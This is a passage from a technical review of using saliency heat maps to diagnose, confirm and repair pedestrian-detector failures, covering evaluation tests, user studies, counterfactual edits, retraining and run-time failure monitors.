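Better fillings do not fix every problem with these tests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred heat maps or spread out their peaks without using the network again. These changes cannot add information about what the network used, yet they improved the maps' ROAD scores in most comparisons. This is another reason to doubt that Liu and colleagues' tuned maps captured human knowledge, since nearly all of the maps' gain came from smoothing.

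An engineer can guard against the worst of these effects by repeating the deletion test with two or three fillings and using a random map, a filled box and a blurred copy of the heat map as baselines. If a method beats all three baselines with every filling, its heat maps probably reflect something about the detector. If the ranking changes with the filling, the scores also depend on the choice of filling.

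### Selected examples in place of measurements

Papers that present new pedestrian detectors often skip these tests and show a few heat maps instead. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector for crowds that found 71.3 per cent of the pedestrians in CrowdHuman, compared with 67.8 per cent for YOLOv11n, the model it was based on. To support their explanation of the improvement, the researchers present Grad-CAM maps for heavily hidden pedestrians. They write that the new detector's attention is "more sharply localized", while YOLOv11n merges neighbouring people into a single blob.

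The gain in pedestrians found was measured on thousands of labelled images, independently of the maps, but the maps give very little support to the explanation for that gain. Grad-CAM's averaging can merge neighbouring people into a blob, and a weak patch over a missed person may only reflect that person's low score. The paper doesn't state the layer, the target score or the colour scale, and it compares detectors with different internal structures, one of them based on a transformer. Differences in any of these could make a map look sharper.

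Wang and colleagues say that the new detector keeps a strong response to partly visible people, and they could have tested this claim with the same pictures. A deletion test on those people, with random maps for comparison and detections matched for strength, would have shown whether the score depended on the highlighted regions. The pictures would still have to be a random sample, because a few chosen scenes cannot show how often the pattern holds.

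## Whether heat maps help people find faults

A heat map can score well on a deletion test and still not help the engineer who reads it. To measure whether heat maps help, researchers give one group of people a model's outputs alone and another group the outputs with heat maps, then compare how well both groups do the same task.

### Benefits depend on the task

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of people working with heat maps, from 52 publications. Among the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, the maps improved people's performance in 26, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. The figures overlap because one study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another.

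In some studies, people judged an image with a model's help, for example to name a bird or make a diagnosis from a scan. In others, they judged the model itself, for example by predicting its output or deciding whether it relied on the wrong cue. Diagnosing failures is the second kind of task. The counts below come from Müller's list of studies and exclude two that mixed both kinds.

| Task | Studies with a no-map comparison | Studies with some benefit |
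|---|---|---|
| Judging the image | 15 | 5 |
| Judging the model | 32 | 21 |
| Judging the model: finding a bug or bias | 9 | 8 |
| Judging the model: understanding why it misclassifies images | 4 | 0 |

The maps helped people judge the model mostly when its predictions were wrong. One suggested reason is that people expect a model to be right about images they find easy themselves, and a map that highlights an odd place corrects that expectation. This is encouraging for engineers, because diagnosis starts from a wrong output.

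The last two rows of the table give reason for caution, though. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a classifier's answers in three experiments. As Müller describes them, heat maps helped people spot a biased classifier and learn how a classifier told two similar kinds of leaf apart, but did not help them understand why a classifier kept confusing two species of fox. A heat map shows where in the image the classifier found its evidence, and the two species look too similar for the location to explain the confusion.

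A heat map has a fair chance of exposing a detector's reliance on zebra crossings, because the highlighted area is separate from the pedestrian. It is less useful when the detector labels a pedestrian a cyclist because of the shape of her torso, since the map will highlight her torso for either label.

These studies are at best a rough guide to how well automotive engineers, safety assessors or accident investigators work with heat maps now. At least 62 per cent tested laypeople, only 6 per cent tested AI experts, and 69 per cent used everyday images. The specialised images were medical scans, sonar pictures and chess positions rather than street scenes. Only 53 per cent of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. The review's literature search ended in February 2024, so it does not cover later studies.

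### Why trust ratings and automatic scores are poor substitutes

Asking engineers whether heat maps make them trust a model more doesn't measure whether the maps help them find faults, though it is easier than testing them on real faults. Müller reports that maps often raised people's stated trust without improving their work with the model. The maps also made people more likely to accept the model's answers, including wrong ones. In one medical study, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy eyes. A high trust rating could therefore mean that the maps have made engineers less likely to look for a fault.

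Automatic scores, such as the area from a deletion test, have the weakness that they measure how a map relates to the model without testing whether it helps people. Müller finds that these scores typically disagree with how well people perform, as do scores for how closely a map matches the regions people select. Even badly distorted maps often did no measurable harm. For example, people estimated the ages of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones, presumably because the hard part was turning wrinkles into a number of years, which no map could help with.

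Faithfulness matters because an engineer who correctly reads a heat map that misrepresents the detector will reach a false conclusion. But even a faithful map may not help the engineer find the fault. A company could test whether maps help by giving its engineers several detectors, some with planted faults. It would then compare how many faults they found, how many they reported that weren't there, and how long they took, with and without maps.

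### Cues that nobody suspects

Such a test should not tell the engineers what to look for. Participants in studies of biased models may know which cue is suspect, but an engineer facing a new failure usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

The group planted a cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures for a single class. They then added the same cue to pictures that the trained classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as biased if it switched to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

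In the user study, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible false cues. Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three explanations:

- SmoothGrad heat maps, which average pixel-level gradients over noisy copies of the image
- TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that someone has named in advance
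- the training images that most influenced the prediction.

They then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the classifier for use. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Biased, no warning | Biased, warning | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
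| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heat maps lowered the median rating for the biased classifier from 4 to 3, which Müller counts as a benefit. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject a classifier that should have failed. Warning participants did not lower the median further. It fell below 3 only among those who had both a warning and TCAV scores. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so they could hide smaller effects.

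Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps can raise false alarms. They used structural similarity, on which identical images score 1, to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the planted cue. For dog pictures containing the tag, the SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 for the biased classifier and 0.73 for the normal one, so heat on the tag was almost no help in telling whether the classifier used it. The gap was larger on hand X-rays, where the maps scored 0.66 for the biased classifier and 0.53 for the normal one. When the cue was a blurred background, maps of the biased dog classifier scored only 0.30, so people would probably have missed the cue even if they were looking for it.

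The study did not test Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM maps may do better or worse. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) is more optimistic about explanations in general. It proposes a common score for how well different kinds of explanation reveal a cue that nobody has identified. A good score would show that the explanation contains information about the cue, but not that an engineer would notice it.

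Adebayo and colleagues recommend testing a suspected cue by computing maps on images that contain it, for the class that the cue favours. An engineer who suspects zebra crossings would therefore map the "person" score in frames with crossings. If nobody has thought of crossings, the engineer needs another source of ideas, such as comparing miss rates by weather, lighting and type of road.

### Maps added to a detector's boxes

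Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, but Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied object detection in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* They found that seeing the detector's output for an image was enough to help people understand which features it used and some aspects of individual detections, particularly false alarms. Adding heat maps didn't help further, although earlier research had found that they helped with classifiers.

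One likely reason is that a box already shows where the detector found something. Someone who sees a "person" box drawn tightly around a bollard can guess that the bollard's shape contributed to the error, so a heat map that highlights the bollard adds little. A missed pedestrian has no box, so this reasoning does not apply. A heat map for a candidate the detector discarded might tell the engineer more, but so might drawing the candidate's box and score on the frame. A fair test would compare the heat map with that simpler display.

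Zhao and Chan's work on ODAM also included a user study, in which people used heat maps to predict which object a detector had found. According to Müller, they did better with maps designed for detectors than with standard ones. Müller lists no comparison with people who had no map, so the result helps an engineer choose between the two kinds but does not establish that either is worth using.

### Errors of reading and how to guard against them

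#### Taking heat on the pedestrian as proof of sound reasoning

People tend to assume that a model is right when its map highlights sensible regions. Müller also reports the reverse error from a study by Balayn and colleagues, in which participants assumed that the highlighted features were relevant when the prediction was correct and irrelevant when it was wrong. However, a detector can use the same feature in both correct and incorrect predictions.

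*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that a heat map's visual design affects whether people think it lines up with an object. An engineer might therefore approve a map in one colour scheme and question the same map in another.

A blind sorting test is a good way to check whether heat maps help an engineer spot false detections. For each of 20 maps, a colleague tosses a coin to choose a correct or a false "person" detection, then prepares the map in one fixed style and crops it so that the answer isn't obvious. The engineer sorts the maps into correct and false by how sensible the heat looks. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If the engineer does no better than guessing, sensible-looking heat is no evidence that a detection is correct.

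#### Stopping at the first plausible story

Balayn and colleagues also found that AI experts could stop searching for further bugs after a few maps suggested one. Suppose an engineer sees heat on a puddle beside a mislabeled pedestrian. The puddle seems to explain the error, so the engineer starts collecting pictures of wet roads. But the real cause might be the pedestrian's position in the frame, as it could have been in Borg's underpass.

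To guard against this, the engineer can write down at least two explanations before acting on either, along with an observation that would distinguish them. If the puddle causes the error, the error should also appear when pedestrians stand near puddles in other parts of the frame, whereas if position causes it, the error should also appear when they stand in the same position on dry roads. Only an experiment that changes one factor and not the other can confirm the cause, but writing down both explanations helps keep the engineer from dismissing the second one before then.

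#### Choosing examples that fit

An engineer who already suspects that the kerb is causing the failures will remember the maps that highlight the kerb. Müller notes that such cherry-picking can leave it unclear whether a problem affects the whole dataset or just a few pictures.

Engineers can guard against seeing false patterns by choosing the sample before looking at any maps and including successes as well as failures. In an invented example, an engineer draws 40 missed pedestrians at random and finds heat on the kerb in the candidate maps of 12 of them, or 30 per cent. If 60 of 200 correctly detected pedestrians also have kerb heat, the share is the same, so the heat does not distinguish misses from detections. A second engineer who doesn't know which cases are misses should do the counting.

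### Captions written by a language model

Reading hundreds of heat maps carefully takes time. *AUTHENTICATION*, the 2025 system in which GPT-4o writes captions from Grad-CAM overlays, was built to automate the job. Its test images place a car or truck from a real photograph on a generated background, and the detector failed on about 6.6 per cent of them. The captions are meant to explain these failures to developers and policymakers. GPT-4o's instructions specify that these readers will see the original image and the caption but not the heat map, so they cannot check the caption against the map.

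The researchers scored captions for 123 car images by hand. They judged separately whether each caption reported a missed object, a wrong class or a false detection, making 369 yes-or-no judgements. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| | Failure occurred | No such failure |
|---|---|---|
| Caption reported it | 73 | 229 |
| Caption did not report it | 24 | 43 |

Only 116 of the 369 judgements (31 per cent) were right. Leaving every caption blank would have scored 74 per cent, because most of the possible failures had not happened. Of the failures listed in the captions, 24 per cent had occurred, compared with 26 per cent if all three failures had been listed for every image. The captions were therefore no use for telling which failures had occurred.

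The paper also reports much better figures for cars, finding that 99 per cent of captions described the image and heat map accurately. For the car images that caused failures, it reports accurate evidence for the errors identified in 97 per cent of cases. But the researchers judged accuracy by reading the images and maps themselves, and did not separately test what caused each error. A caption can correctly report heat on the road even if the road did not contribute to the missed detection.

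The group edited some images and found that the failures persisted when they changed the car's colour or the season. This is a step towards testing causes, but they leave checking the captions with such edits to future work. They also report that the detector's focus shifted to the road in 67 per cent of the images with missed cars. They do not give the same figure for images in which it found the car, so the percentage does not link heat on the road to the misses.

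*AUTHENTICATION* suggests giving GPT-4o the detection results in future. This should stop GPT-4o from reporting failures that did not happen, but it would also remove the system's safeguard against explanations fitted to the outcome.

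## Confirming a suspected cause and repairing the detector

A zebra crossing that lights up on a heat map is only a suspected cause. To find out whether the detector depends on it, the engineer has to change the crossing and see whether the detections change.

### An edit and its control

The engineer first writes down the suspected cue and the expected effect, for instance that the detector will miss more pedestrians if the crossing beneath them is removed. The image edit should remove the stripes and leave everything else unchanged, including the pedestrians' shoes and shadows. Painting dark asphalt over white stripes also darkens the road, so it helps to make a second version in a uniform pale grey that keeps the average brightness.

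Every edit leaves traces, such as blurred seams, and the detector may react to those. A control edit uses the same tool on an equal area elsewhere in the frame, such as plain road beside the crossing. A stricter control repaints the crossing with identical stripes, so the seams run around the pedestrian's feet in both the test edit and the control.

Engineers need to test a suspected cause on new frames, because the frames that prompted the suspicion will tend to confirm it. An engineer who tests 20 irrelevant cues at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect one to pass by chance. Repeating the test on new footage, preferably from other streets, eliminates most of these false positives.

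### A worked example with 200 pedestrians

In this invented example, an engineer suspects from a heat map that zebra crossings cause detection failures. She collects 200 new images, each showing a different pedestrian on a crossing, and runs the detector on each image before and after painting out the stripes.

| | Detected without crossing | Missed without crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected with crossing | 134 | 46 | 180 |
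| Missed with crossing | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The detector finds 180 pedestrians with the crossing and 140 without it. McNemar's test, which suits paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 52 pedestrians whose result changed. If the edit had no systematic effect, about half of them should have changed in each direction. Instead, the detector lost 46 and gained 6:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(46-6)^2}{46+6} = \frac{1600}{52} \approx 30.8$$

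Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and a value this large less than once in ten million. The detection rate fell by 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 13 to 27 points.

The detector still finds 176 pedestrians after the control edit, so editing alone lowers detection by about 2 points, and the crossing accounts for most of the rest of the drop. The engineer should also compare the two edited versions directly. If the detector finds 41 pedestrians only after the control edit and 5 only after the crossing edit, the statistic is 36² / 46, or about 28.2.

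The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 images were ten consecutive frames of each of 20 people, and each person's frames all changed together, the effective statistic would fall to 3.1, which is not significant.

Even with 200 different people, the result doesn't explain every miss. The detector still found 134 of the original 180 pedestrians without the stripes, so most detections did not depend on them. The test also doesn't establish that a missing crossing caused a particular failure in the middle of a block. To test this, the engineer can paint a crossing into the image under the person the detector missed and check whether a matching box appears. She should also paint the same stripes into images of empty streets to check whether they produce false detections.

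Counting detections at one threshold can also hide large effects. A pedestrian whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 still counts as detected at a threshold of 0.25, so the engineer should record the change in each raw score.

The engineer can use the same data to test the heat maps by dividing the 180 detected pedestrians into those whose maps highlighted the crossing and those whose maps did not. If the detector misses the same share of each group after the edit, the maps highlighted a real cue but did not show which detections relied on it.

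### Matching images when editing is impractical

Some suspected causes, such as a pedestrian's build or clothing, are hard to edit cleanly in an image. The engineer can instead compare pedestrians who differ in that respect but are otherwise alike.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, studied 24,424 pedestrians from the CARLA driving simulator. Their network labels every pixel, and they scored each pedestrian by the IoU between the labelled region and the true one. Two of the simulator's pedestrian figures, numbers 9 and 23, scored worst. When comparing one of these with a high-scoring figure, they paired the pedestrians most alike in distance, visibility, size, pixel count and horizontal position.

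| High-scoring figure | Lead over figure 9: all | Lead over figure 9: matched | Lead over figure 23: all | Lead over figure 23: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Matching almost removed figure 9's disadvantage, so the figure itself was probably not the problem; it had appeared more often in difficult situations. Figure 23's disadvantage grew slightly after matching, which makes its appearance a likely cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that extra training images of figure 23 could help, whereas extra images of figure 9, which the unmatched scores alone would have led a team to add, would be inefficient.

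The matching also helps locate the real difficulty. The examples from figure 9 with a close counterpart in figure 8 scored 0.51 on average, and those without one scored 0.39. The engineer can search the unmatched examples for what they have in common.

This approach can balance only recorded attributes. The study also excluded pedestrians with an IoU of zero, so it covers people the network outlined badly but not those it missed completely.

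### Weaknesses that appear only in miss rates

A heat map describes one output for one image, so it cannot show that a detector misses one kind of pedestrian more often than another. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors for such differences, using 194,909 pedestrians in street scenes from 31 European cities. Six of the detectors were trained on CityPersons, a standard pedestrian dataset, and two were general-purpose YOLOv12 models with no special pedestrian training. Software sorted the pedestrians by pose, based on the positions of their joints and the direction they faced.

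At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of pedestrians on average. The average differences between groups were as follows.

| Group with more misses | Comparison group | Difference in miss rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | At least one elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
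| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |

Side views matter because they often show people crossing the car's path. A person whose legs are straight and together is often standing still, perhaps waiting at the kerb.

A single heat map would not reveal the link between closed legs and missed detections. Given the sizes of the two groups, the averages imply that the detectors missed about 27 per cent of people with closed legs and 20 per cent of the others. Roughly three-quarters of the misses in the closed-leg group would therefore have occurred even at the other group's rate, and the heat map of one missed person could not show whether that miss was among the extra cases.

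The differences are only associations. When a pedestrian is seen from the side, the near arm and leg often hide the far ones, so the effect of viewing direction is hard to separate from that of occlusion. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, and every difference remained in the same direction, which makes small image size an unlikely explanation. Unlike Gannamaneni and colleagues, they did not match pedestrians on all the other attributes at once. A simulator could settle the question by rendering the same person in the same place with legs together and apart.

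Hidden joints had larger effects, raising the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points for a lower-body joint, 12.2 for an upper-body joint and 4.7 for a part of the head. Galdi and Giot, however, found a larger effect for the upper body than the lower body when they covered each artificially in drone images. In street scenes, when a pedestrian's ankles are hidden, a parked car is often covering much more of the body, so the two studies did not test the same thing.

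### Choosing a repair

The repair should address the confirmed cause. If the threshold or NMS removed a good candidate, changing that step may be enough. If the detector depends on crossings because most of its training pedestrians were on them, the training set needs more people away from crossings and more crossings without people, so that a crossing no longer predicts a pedestrian.

The training labels may also be at fault. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) sorted a leading detector's recurring errors by hand. They then improved the labels and found that even a small portion of corrected data helped.

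Retraining a detector on the images it gets wrong can make it less accurate. *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* (2018), which did not use heat maps, describes retraining a pedestrian detector on road frames that contained only its own false detections. The detector then produced fewer false detections, but its overall accuracy fell, perhaps because it learned to reject false boxes at the expense of finding people. A revised scheme, which kept the network closer to its previous state, lowered the miss rate from 0.24 to 0.14 at 0.1 false detections per image.

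### How much heat maps add to a repair

Judging a repair guided by heat maps requires comparing it with one that uses the same amount of new data but no heat maps. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) reports this comparison for six networks, most of them for cameras that watch the driver. Its method, HUDD, has four steps.

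1. Compute heat maps for every image the network got wrong, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through each layer.
2. Group the images whose maps are similar, and have engineers inspect a few from each group.
3. From a pool of unlabelled images, select those whose maps are closest to the groups, and label them.
4. Retrain the network on the old training set plus the new images, repeating images from small groups so that rare errors carry as much weight as common ones.

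The gaze network's 5,371 errors fell into 16 groups, so an engineer who looked at five images per group would inspect only 80. Grouping also revealed a cue that the engineers had not listed in advance. Two groups of head-pose errors showed people with visible teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Fahmy and colleagues treat such shared features as plausible causes, but they did not edit the teeth out to check.

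The table shows the percentage of correct results on the test images. The middle column shows results for the better of two alternatives that chose new images at random with the same labelling budget.

| Task | Before retraining | Random selection | Selection by heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 |
| Head pose | 44.07 | 66.73 | 68.13 |
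| Facial landmarks | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 |

Heat maps gave the best result every time, but by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. Across the six tasks combined, random selection achieved 93 per cent of the improvement. A company that reported only the first and last columns would credit the heat maps with gains that came mostly from extra data. The networks were not pedestrian detectors, and the maps did not come from Grad-CAM.

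Zhao and Chan made a repair closer to pedestrian detection. Their modified NMS uses ODAM maps to tell overlapping people apart, and it found more of the people in CrowdHuman. The maps were part of the repair, but it was already well known that NMS deletes correct detections in crowds.

### Training against reliance on the background

Another kind of repair changes what the network learns from the images it already has. During training, it adds a penalty for heat outside the object. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes one such penalty, from a classifier called GAIN, which compares the Grad-CAM map with a mask of the object. In simplified form, the quantity that training minimises is

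$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(L_{ij}-M_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the map's value in one of its $Z$ cells, $M_{ij}$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Heat on a zebra crossing would add to the total, so training would push the network to reduce it.

*Tell Me Where to Look* (2018), the paper that introduced GAIN, tested the method on a deliberately biased set of images. An ordinary classifier was almost always right when the background and viewpoint were familiar, but when both changed it was right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With object boxes for 5 per cent of the training images, GAIN reportedly classified every image in both test sets correctly. The images were not street scenes, and the task had only two classes.

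*Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) applies a related idea to a model that turns camera images directly into driving actions. Its training masks mark pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs, lane markings and road borders. Driving depends on the signs and road features too, so penalizing attention to everything except pedestrians and vehicles could make the model worse. A pedestrian detector may also legitimately use the scene around a pedestrian.

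*Where Not to Learn* (2026) applies its penalty only to training images that the model already classifies correctly with more than 75 per cent confidence. If an engineer used the same rule for a detector, missed pedestrians would not contribute to the penalty.

Penalizing heat on the background trains the network to produce clean maps, but the network may still use the background. For example, a crossing's stripes can influence the score through the cell at a pedestrian's knees, and the penalty would miss this because that cell lies on the pedestrian. After such training, a clean Grad-CAM map is no longer independent evidence that the network ignores the crossing, so the engineer has to paint out the crossings again and count the lost detections.

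### Checking what the repair broke

If the retrained detector finds 140 of the 200 pedestrians both with and without the crossing, it no longer depends on the crossing, but only because it now misses 40 more people when the crossing is present. A successful repair would raise the number found without the crossing towards 180 and still find at least 180 with it.

A higher overall total can hide new misses. If a retrained detector finds 4,560 of 5,000 pedestrians in the old test set, up from 4,500, it may have gained 140 detections and lost 80. The engineer should look at those 80 pedestrians separately, since they might all be children or wheelchair users. The engineer should also compare the two versions at thresholds that give the same number of false detections per image, because retraining can shift all the scores.

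Both effects appeared in the pose study, in which Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the smaller YOLOv12 model further on CityPersons and compared it with the original on the same pedestrians.

| Measure | Original | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at threshold 0.25 | 19.8% | 22.9% |
| Miss rate at threshold 0.75 | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Extra misses for closed legs, threshold 0.75 | 12.6 points | 6.8 points |
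| Extra misses for side views compared with back views, threshold 0.75 | 7.7 points | 11.5 points |

Whether the training helped overall depends on the threshold. The training nearly halved the disadvantage for people with closed legs but increased it for people seen from the side, who are more likely to be crossing the road. Testing only the leg problem would have made the repair look successful.

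### Detectors built to be interpretable

Engineers could instead build the detector so that its calculations are easier to follow. Feifel's (2025) dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, develops two such designs. Both represent each image position by a list of numbers and compare it with a few reference lists. Training moves the lists for positions of the same kind closer to their reference list and away from the others.

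The simpler design learns four references, called prototypes, for pedestrians in general. It is not very interpretable, because when Feifel displays the pedestrians closest to each prototype, it is hard to tell what distinguishes the groups. His concept-based design uses labelled body parts instead, with references for the head, torso, arm and leg. For a doubtful pedestrian, an engineer could check which parts the network recognised and how closely each one matched.

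The table compares both designs with ordinary detectors of similar structure. It gives the miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians, averaged over several allowed rates of false detections.

| Test images and detector | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: ordinary | 1.16% | 3.07% |
| Cityscapes: prototypes | 0.16% | 3.66% |
| Synthetic streets: ordinary | 2.71% | 1.95% |
| Synthetic streets: body-part concepts | 2.44% | 1.69% |

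Feifel concludes that interpretability need not reduce performance, and the figures broadly support him. They are weaker evidence that interpretability improves performance. The ordinary Cityscapes detector scored 2.61 per cent in the foreground before he retrained it and used this measure to choose which saved version to keep. Its score then changed by more than the prototype detector's one-point lead. With a different backbone, the concept-based detector did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 3.38 per cent against 3.24.

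The concepts helped more clearly when the training images were synthetic and the test images were real. The foreground miss rate was 9.98 per cent with concepts and 11.74 per cent without. Further training on unlabelled real images lowered the rate to 3.09 per cent, although an ordinary detector trained on labelled real images reached 0.24 per cent.

The body parts do not fully explain a box, because the network doesn't build its boxes from them. Simple rules only check whether a box contains at least one recognised part. A close match with the "leg" reference also doesn't show which pixels made that position look like a leg. Zebra stripes beside the leg could have contributed, and the engineer would still have to paint them out to check.

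## Automatic checks, run-time warnings and safety evidence

Engineers usually compute a heat map after a detector has failed. A company could also compute maps automatically for every new version of the detector, use them in the car to warn of failures, or include them in its evidence that the car is safe. The maps need to be more reliable for these uses, because software or an outside assessor may act on them without the checks an engineer would make when diagnosing a failure.

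### Checking a new version before release

After their underpass experiment, Borg and colleagues proposed an automatic check of where the heat falls in an image. In one image, the classifier labelled a pedestrian correctly with 98.9 per cent confidence, but the heat lay outside the box drawn around the person. An accuracy test would pass this image, but they argue that an automated test should fail it because the classifier seems to have relied on the wrong pixels. They planned to add the check to the software that retrains and tests a model, and to extend it to detectors such as YOLO, but had not yet built it.

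For a detector, the software could compute a map for the raw "person" score of each correctly detected pedestrian, then calculate the share of the heat inside the pedestrian's true box $B$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}}$$

The test fails if $s$ is below a chosen cut-off. A blank map makes the denominator zero and should trigger a separate error, because the software may have used the wrong output branch.

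The cut-off is hard to choose because a coarse map puts heat outside the box even when the detector relied only on the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian's box is 36 pixels wide and 90 high, and the map has a single bright cell centred exactly on the pedestrian. If each cell covers 96 pixels of the camera frame, linear interpolation spreads the heat and leaves only 24 per cent of it inside the box, so the map would fail a cut-off of 50 per cent.

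Borg and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance by the size of the box, or replacing the box with the person's exact outline. In this example, an outline would capture even less of the heat. Enlarging the box by one cell on every side would capture all of it, but the box would then have about 20 times the area and include any zebra crossing under her feet.

Grad-CAM's averaging would cause more false alarms in crowds, because it puts much of the heat on other people. The check would then fail many detections regardless of which parts of the image the detector had used.

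Heat outside the box does not always indicate a fault, even when the heat map is accurate. The road around a person's feet helps show how far away they are, and therefore how tall they should appear. A detector could use this to reject a small figure on a poster. A check that failed every detection that relies on its surroundings would push developers to remove useful context. A detector trained to keep its heat inside the boxes could also pass the check and still depend on crossings.

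A better check would use the map only to choose what to edit. The software could fill in the hottest region outside each pedestrian's box and run the detector again, then repeat this with another region of the same size at a similar distance from the box. If the first edit removes many more detections than the second, the new version depends on something outside the pedestrian, and an engineer can decide whether this is reasonable. For 2,000 pedestrians, the check takes 4,000 extra runs, or 40 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run.

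### ThirdEye: warnings from unusual heat maps

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether unusual heat maps can warn that a self-driving system is about to fail. The driving system was DAVE-2, an end-to-end network from Nvidia that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. It drove around a simulated track at a constant 30 mph, and leaving the track counted as a failure. The tests involved no pedestrians.

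Stocco and colleagues made the maps with SmoothGrad, the pixel-gradient method, using 20 noisy copies of each image. They chose it partly because they mistakenly believed that Grad-CAM does not work on networks that output a number. The same experiment could be done with Grad-CAM.

ThirdEye turns each map into a single score in one of three ways:

- the average heat over all pixels
- the average change in heat since the previous map
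- the error made by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild maps from normal driving, when it rebuilds the new map.

The published formula for the change score adds up signed differences. If heat moved from the road to the sky and the total stayed the same, the score would be zero. The software may use absolute values, because Stocco and colleagues describe all the scores as positive.

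The tool then takes the highest or the average score in each short window of driving, and the highest worked better. To set the warning threshold, the group fitted a probability distribution to scores from normal, sunny driving and chose its 95th percentile. About 5 per cent of normal windows should therefore trigger a false warning, or one every 20 seconds on average with one-second windows.

The test set contained 349 failures from 71 simulated laps. Rain, snow, fog and darkness, none of which the network had seen in training, caused 34 per cent of them. The rest came from sunny-weather driving with 20 deliberately damaged versions of the network, some of them trained on wrongly labelled data. The table shows the average results for warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

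| Score used for the warning | Failures predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average heat | 89% | 55% |
| Change in heat | 99% | 44% |
| Autoencoder error on heat maps | 96% | 44% |
| SelfOracle: autoencoder error on camera images | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye predicted 98 per cent of failures up to three seconds ahead, according to the paper's headline figure, which matches the change score's result at three seconds. The change score missed almost none of the failures of damaged networks. SelfOracle, an earlier tool that flags unusual camera images, missed about a quarter of them, probably because the images themselves were normal.

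However, 56 per cent of the change score's warnings were false, rising to about 70 per cent in the most severe weather and lighting. Stocco and colleagues write in one place that they counted false warnings in normal driving, and in another that they measured precision in disturbed conditions, so these percentages can't be converted into false warnings per hour. They designed for the 5 per cent rate but did not measure it on separate normal laps.

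The result may not carry over to missed pedestrians. A network about to steer off the road may be responding strangely to the whole scene, but a detector that misses one person may process the rest of the street normally, and its heat maps for the other road users could look ordinary.

### Predicting missed objects without a heat map

Later monitors directly use the detector's feature maps. *LFA* averages each feature map at four depths of a camera detector's backbone. A small network uses the averages to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame.

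On the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K, LFA's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a random frame with a missed object gets a higher warning score than a random frame without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The lowest result was for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, where LFA flagged 97 per cent of the frames with a missed object. Its published scores imply that about 31 per cent of the frames it flagged there had no missed object. If two-thirds of all frames contained a miss, flagging every frame would do almost as well.

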